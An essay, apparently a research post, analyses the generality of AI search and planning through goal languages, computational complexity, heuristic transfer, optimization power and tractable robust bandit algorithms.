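The synthesis tools that do well in competitions accept any LTL formula, although no program can handle every formula in a reasonable time. Whether that limit is a defect depends on how many goals a general searcher has to handle. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, Wentworth (2022) requires only "a fairly broad range" of goals and doesn't specify the range.

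His examples are fairly modest. They include driving from Los Angeles to Seattle, fitting a grocery trip into a busy day, and a colleague's job of finding housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and organizing a weekly online event. In temporal logic, finding the housing and shipping the books are goals of reaching a state by a deadline, and the weekly event is a recurring goal. All of these goals would probably fit in short formulas.

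One way to make "fairly broad" precise is to compare goal languages, calling one searcher more general than another if it accepts every goal the other accepts and some further ones. This works better than counting goals, because a program can accept infinitely many goals that all have the same form and that one formula solves. An example is matrix inversion for least-squares problems, where a program finds the values that come closest to satisfying a list of equations. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Oliver Sourbut objected that the definition seems to cover this case. He would reserve "search" for processes that propose candidates and evaluate them.

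Comparing languages by the goals they can express also has limits. LTL and PPLTL+ can express the same goals, so the comparison ranks them equally, although synthesis is exponentially harder for LTL. The comparison also leaves out the range of worlds a planner can handle. A planner that accepts every LTL goal but works only in worlds where actions have no preconditions isn't very general.

### Goal-completeness

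Liron Shapira proposed a much more ambitious standard. He calls an AI *goal-complete* if it accepts an arbitrary goal and returns actions that effectively steer the future toward it. He modeled the term on Turing-completeness, a machine's ability to run any other machine's program. Early video games such as Breakout had their own logic circuits, but later games ran as software on general-purpose processors, and Shapira expects AI to converge on goal-complete systems in the same way.

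One commenter objected that no system can be better than another at achieving arbitrary goals, citing the "no free lunch" theorem. If every way of assigning values to a finite set of candidates is equally likely, testing one candidate reveals nothing about the rest, so no method of choosing which to test next beats blind search on average. Another commenter replied that the goals people care about aren't random.

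The theorem applies to searchers that learn about a goal only by testing candidates, whereas a planner has a description of the goal and a model of what its actions do. In the courier's building, breadth-first search finds a shortest plan for every state the courier can reach. A courier that acts at random takes longer on average to reach each of these states except its starting state, so the planner still has an advantage when results are averaged over all these goals.

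The length of goals is a more serious limit. The thirty-parcel building has about 6.9 × 10^18 states, and any set of them could be a goal. There are so many of these sets that most take about 6.9 × 10^18 bits to write down in any language. A searcher that accepts "arbitrary" goals can therefore accept only those short enough for someone to state.

The same commenter asked whether a machine that tries random actions until it happens to reach the goal would count as goal-complete. Shapira agreed that a system that steers too slowly or weakly is a degenerate case, and compared it to a Turing machine that lists every possible output. His definition therefore depends mostly on the word "effectively", which the analogy with Turing-completeness doesn't help to explain. A universal machine can run another machine's program with a modest slowdown because the program lists the steps, whereas a searcher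 given only a goal has to find the steps itself. That search is the part of planning and synthesis that takes a lot of computation.

### The trade-off argument

The complexity results suggest an argument that generality and tractability conflict:

1. A general-purpose searcher accepts a rich goal language.
2. Rich goal languages have intractable worst cases.
3. A general-purpose searcher must therefore accept a narrower language or fail on some of the goals it accepts.

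A goal language can be rich in the sense of being expressive or of being succinct, and generality seems to require only expressiveness. Deterministic parity automata can express every LTL goal, and with the game-solving algorithm that Kalai reported in November 2026, synthesis from them takes polynomial time when the world is an explicit graph. The doubly exponential worst case of LTL comes from its succinctness. The argument that a general searcher must narrow its goals therefore also has to assume that the searcher must accept goals in a succinct notation. That is plausible, since users won't want to write out an automaton with 2^1024 states, but it concerns their convenience more than the range of goals.

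LTL synthesis is provably intractable in the worst case, but for planning in a predictable world, worst-case intractability depends on the conjecture that P and PSPACE differ. Wentworth writes that a general-purpose search process need not solve all compactly specifiable problems, because that would be NP-hard. Calling NP-hard problems intractable assumes that P ≠ NP, which is unproved but supported by many failed attempts to find fast algorithms. Fortnow's example in Computational Complexity is finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another, for which nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Solving every compactly specifiable problem is much harder than "NP-hard" implies, since some planning tasks with numbers are undecidable.

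The argument's biggest weakness is that narrowing the goal language may not help. Planning is PSPACE-complete even if the only goal is to make a single variable true, and EXPTIME-complete if outcomes are also unpredictable. A searcher that accepted only such goals would still fail on some tasks. To guarantee polynomial time, its designer would also have to restrict the worlds it plans in, for example by limiting the preconditions and effects of actions.

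The remaining option is to fail on some goals, which Wentworth's definition already allows. His colleague presumably couldn't have found housing for thirteen thousand people at two days' notice, but he is still a general-purpose problem solver. The trade-off argument's conclusion is therefore true for languages with intractable worst cases, but it gives a designer little reason to remove goals from the language.

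### Running a special solver beside a general one

Adding goals to a language doesn't make the old goals harder to solve. Suppose a designer extends a tool from GR(1) goals to all of LTL. The new version can check whether a formula has the GR(1) form in one pass, then use the old solver if it does and a general LTL solver if it doesn't. GR(1) goals then take only slightly longer than before.

If no quick check can predict which solver will be faster, the tool can alternate between them one step at a time and stop when either finishes. If the special solver needs five seconds and the general one ten hours, the tool finishes in about ten seconds. With k solvers, the time is at most about k times that of the fastest, plus some overhead for switching.

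The tool uses the answer from whichever solver finishes first, so that answer must be reliable. If one solver is a language model that proposes circuits, a model checker must verify each circuit before the tool can stop. An answer of "no plan exists" is harder to check, because in a predictable world there may be no short proof of it. The tool should accept that answer only from a solver its designers have reason to believe is correct.

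The reply also applies only to goals written in the old language, not to every new way of writing the same goals. A user could join a GR(1) goal by "and" to a long formula that is true of every run. The goal's meaning stays the same, but the combined formula no longer has the GR(1) form. Deciding whether an LTL formula is true of every run is PSPACE-complete, so the tool can't always recognize quickly that the goal is an easy one.

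In practice, a planner that accepts richer goals can still handle simpler ones with little extra time, as De Giacomo and colleagues found when they tested Plan4Past on ordinary final-state goals.

After the extension, the time bound no longer covers every goal the tool accepts, only those it recognizes as GR(1). This matters to users who can't tell which goals are easy, and to operators who let strangers submit goals, since a short formula could tie up the machine.

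The range of goals a searcher accepts could also matter to the searcher itself if it creates its own subgoals. Wentworth calls a search process *retargetable* if it works for any goal in a wide class, and he notes that such a process can call itself. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco. He expects trained AI systems to develop retargetable search partly because this recursion is useful and because one reusable process is more compact than many specialized ones.

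But the recursion in his example needs only a simple goal language. A route between two cities breaks down into routes between cities, and a delivery through a closed door breaks down into opening the door and then carrying the parcel through. Each of these subgoals is to reach a state. A searcher could therefore have the recursive structure Wentworth describes without accepting temporal goals, and accepting them wouldn't force it to use them as subgoals.

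### How far heuristics carry over to new goals

Even if the old solver stays available, a new goal may need new heuristics. If every goal needed its own heuristics, a general searcher would be little more than a large collection of specialized ones. Wentworth argues that heuristics depend mostly on the environment and much less on the goal.

Wentworth's main example is a maze. If a planner ignores the walls, the shortest route is a straight line, so straight-line distance can guide its search through the real maze. The same heuristic works for many starting points and destinations. Ignoring some constraints, called *problem relaxation*, is also a general method for generating heuristics. Someone whose calendar is nearly full can start by looking only for a free slot, whether for a meeting, a workout or a film. Wentworth expects such heuristics to carry over from one goal to another because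 goals in the same environment share constraints, such as physical laws and limited time and money. He also thinks distant parts of the world affect each other mostly through a few summary quantities, so influencing those quantities helps with many goals.

Some search heuristics carry over well between goals of the same kind but less well between different kinds of goals. A classical planner can automatically compute a heuristic like FF's, which relaxes the problem by ignoring actions' negative effects, for any task in its input language. But such heuristics are a poor guide to avoidance goals and patrols. Similarly, straight-line distance works for any goal that is a place, but "stay out of the office" has no destination to measure to.

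A commenter on Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* offered the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Stockfish combines a search, which could serve other goals, with heuristics that estimate which side is winning. If the goal were instead to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has, those estimates would be of little use, and someone would probably have to recompute its table of solved endgames. That goal is trivial, because players start with the most pawns they will ever have, but the objection works for a goal such as keeping as many pawns as possible until move forty. Stockfish could reuse the rules of chess and the method for computing an endgame table, but it would need a new table and new estimates.

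The same commenter compared random sorting with quicksort to show how much work specialization can save. Shuffling twenty items until they happen to be in order takes about 2.4 × 10^18 shuffles on average, while quicksort typically needs around a hundred comparisons. But quicksort works equally well for alphabetical order, order by price or any other consistent order the user supplies. It is fast because it exploits the structure that all these goals share, so it is better evidence for Wentworth's view than against it.

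In the same discussion, another commenter distinguished a system that calls a search subroutine with many different subgoals from one that is a single search with only one goal. Training would presumably fill the second kind with heuristics specific to its goal, since keeping them general would gain nothing. Wentworth said he had roughly the first kind in mind. Their disagreement therefore depends more on how often a system needs to change goals than on whether general heuristics exist.

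### The price of being able to change goals

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Millidge argues that a system needs a lot of computation to be able to switch to any goal while it is running. The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system's intelligence and goals can vary independently. Millidge still accepts that people could design a capable system for any one goal.

A system with a separate world model, planner and reward function can easily take on a new goal, because only the reward function has to change. But planning afresh at every step takes a lot of computation. Many reinforcement learning systems instead learn a policy, which maps each situation directly to an action. Using a policy takes little computation, but one that works well for its original goal may be very bad for another.

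The courier's 96-state building shows what is at stake. Suppose the courier wants to look up the best next action without any search:

| Goals the courier can serve by lookup | Entries in the table |
|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 96 |
| Reaching any one chosen state | 96 × 96 = 9,216 |
| Reaching any chosen set of states | 96 × 2^96, or about 7.6 × 10^30 |

Alternatively, the courier can store only a one-page description of its actions and search at most 96 states for each new goal. In a building this small, that is clearly better if its goals keep changing. In the thirty-parcel building, a search could take far longer, so storing a policy for common goals becomes more attractive.

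Specialization can also discard information. A courier that only ever delivers parcel 1 doesn't need to know where parcel 2 is, so it can track 24 states instead of 96. If someone asks for parcel 2, better planning won't help, because the courier hasn't kept track of it. Millidge argues that a fully flexible system must learn and store information that is useless for its current goal, in case it is needed for a later one.

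This is a better objection to generality than the trade-off argument, because it concerns the resources a searcher uses on ordinary problems rather than in rare worst cases. It also shows that the parallel-solver reply assumes there is room for another solver. A program can usually store one more solver on disk, but a neural network of fixed size may have to lose some skill at old goals to learn new ones.

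A system can also combine the two extremes by keeping policies for goals that come up often and planning for the rest. Millidge describes a range of designs from full specialization to full generality and says the key question is how steeply the required computation rises along it, but doesn't measure this. The planning and synthesis competitions provide some rough evidence. General language models have matched or beaten dedicated tools at both tasks, while using far more computing power than the classical planners, so generality there seems to have required much more computation without reducing the number of problems solved.

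### Optimization power in bits

A narrower goal language might also seem to limit how strongly a searcher can shape the world. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring this strength by the fraction p of all possible outcomes that are at least as preferred as the one achieved. The optimization power is log2(1/p) bits, so each additional bit halves p.

Suppose the courier's owner wants parcel 1 in the workshop, would settle for the office, and considers everything else equally bad. Of the 96 states, 24 have the parcel in the workshop, so getting it there is worth log2(96/24) = 2 bits. If the courier only gets it to the office, 48 states are at least as good, so the result is worth 1 bit. If the goal were one exact state, reaching it would be worth about 6.6 bits.

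The measure depends on how small the target is and not on how much computation it takes to hit it:

| Goal | Fraction of states that satisfy it | Bits | What planning involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thirty parcels in the workshop | 1 in 4^30 | 60 | About 120 actions, easy to find |
| Final state of the thirty-variable counter | 1 in 2^30 | 30 | Over a billion actions, all of them forced |
| "Accepting" variable true in an encoded Turing machine | 1 in 2 | 1 | PSPACE-complete |

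The delivery goal is worth sixty times as many bits as the Turing machine goal but is far easier to plan for. Picking states at random would take about 10^18 attempts on average to find one with all the parcels in the workshop, but a planner can deliver them one at a time.

Goals about infinite runs make the mismatch even clearer. For these, the fraction p can be the probability that a courier acting at random meets the goal. Such a courier returns to the depot infinitely often with probability 1, so the goal of doing so counts as 0 bits. It also eventually enters the office with probability 1, so the goal of never entering the office counts as infinitely many bits. Yet a courier can meet that goal by standing in the depot and opening and closing the door forever.

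Commenters on Yudkowsky's post noticed that the measure leaves out effort. One complained that it includes neither the number of trials nor any other common way of judging an optimization process. Another suggested using "power" for the effect on the world and "effort" for the resources the search uses, which are the subject of complexity theory. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the two separate, since a problem that is hard for one mind may be trivial for another. But he included effort in his definition of intelligence, which is *efficient* optimization across many domains.

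A searcher restricted to final-state goals can't aim at particular kinds of runs, but on this measure it loses no power over final states. The smallest target is a single state, which the simplest language can specify by listing the value of every variable. For n variables, that is worth n bits if all combinations of values count as possible states, and no richer language can do better.

### A fixed budget

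The size of the problems a searcher can handle depends on its bits of optimization power and on how fast the number of steps grows with the length of the goal. Suppose it has a budget of 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. If a goal of length n takes 2^n steps, the searcher can handle goals up to n = 100. If it takes 2^(2^n) steps, the limit is n = 6, because 2^6 is 64, which is under 100, and 2^7 is 128, which is over.

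At 10^18 steps per second, the times are:

| Goal length n | Time at 2^n steps | Time at 2^(2^n) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Far less than a second | About 18 seconds |
| 7 | Far less than a second | About 11 trillion years |
| 100 | About 40,000 years | Out of reach |

Doubling the budget raises the largest n the searcher can handle from 100 to 101 at the singly exponential rate, but leaves it at 6 at the doubly exponential rate. The searcher would need 2^28 (about 268 million) times its original budget to handle n = 7 at the doubly exponential rate.

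A goal's length doesn't measure how many bits it is worth, as the one-bit Turing machine goal shows. The hardest goals of each length require doubly exponential computation, but synthesis tools routinely solve specifications much longer than six symbols. So it doesn't follow that the richer language cuts the searcher's optimization power from 100 bits to 6.

The searcher can also split its budget. If it gives 2^99 steps to a solver for the simple language and 2^99 to a solver for the rich one, it can handle simple goals up to n = 99, instead of 100, and all rich goals up to n = 6. If it can tell which language a goal belongs to, it can give the whole budget to the matching solver and keep the limit of 100 for simple goals.

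### When a proof is worth a restriction

The case for restrictions is much stronger if the designer needs a proof that the searcher will do well on every input it accepts. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, looked for learning problems where such a proof is possible. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an option, called an arm, and sees an outcome that determines its reward. In a *robust* bandit, even the correct theory describes the outcomes only partly, and an adversary controls whatever the theory leaves open.

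For example, suppose an arm is a number x between −1 and 1, and the outcome is a point (y1, y2) in a disc of radius 1. The correct theory is that y1 averages x/2, with no further restriction on y2. If the reward is y1 + y2, the adversary will make y2 as low as possible within the disc. Choosing x = 0 then guarantees an average reward of −1, while x = 1 guarantees about 0.50 − 0.87 = −0.37, the best possible. The learner doesn't know at first that y1 averages x/2. Its *regret* after T rounds is T times the best guarantee minus its expected total reward.

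Kosoy and Pathak give an algorithm whose regret grows roughly as √T and whose running time is polynomial. It applies when arms and outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and the theory consists of linear equations that meet a technical condition. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that represents what it has learned about these equations. It picks the arm that looks best on optimistic assumptions and plays it until the average outcome no longer fits the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and picks again. It repeats this only about log T times. An earlier version played each arm for a fixed number of rounds, and its regret grew as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the earlier version's regret would be 10,000 and the new version's would be 1,000. The language model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes. No algorithm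 can do much better, because known lower bounds for a simpler bandit problem also grow as √T.

Any of three small changes makes the problem NP-hard: letting the outcomes fill a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, letting the arms fill a general shape with flat faces, or allowing equations that multiply the arm, the outcome and the unknown parameters together. In each case, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the correct theory. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where learning is hard even though planning is easy.

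Pathak (2026), in a post about the paper, explains why such narrow results might be worth having. He argues that aligning a superintelligent AI will require learning algorithms with proofs of statistical and computational efficiency, and that these algorithms must work in environments where standard learning theory fails, such as those containing other agents as capable as the learner. On this view, a searcher needs a guarantee that it will be fast on every goal it accepts. It loses that guarantee when it adds a general solver for hard goals, because it can then be slow on a few unpredictable ones.

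A designer needs proofs to make promises about a searcher, but that doesn't by itself limit which goals the searcher can accept. A tool could accept all of LTL and tell the user, before it starts, whether a goal belongs to a class with a proved time bound. The user could then run goals outside those classes only where a failure wouldn't be dangerous.

A restricted goal language also wouldn't be enough for the proofs Pathak wants. Kosoy and Pathak's problem becomes NP-hard when the shape of the outcomes changes, even if the reward stays linear, so the restrictions must cover the world as well as the goal. Pathak also doubts that people can write down precisely what they want a superintelligent AI to do, just as they can't write a definition of a cat that a program could use, even though they can recognize one in a picture. If he is right, the most important goals may not be expressible in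 any of these formal languages, and the searcher would have to learn them.
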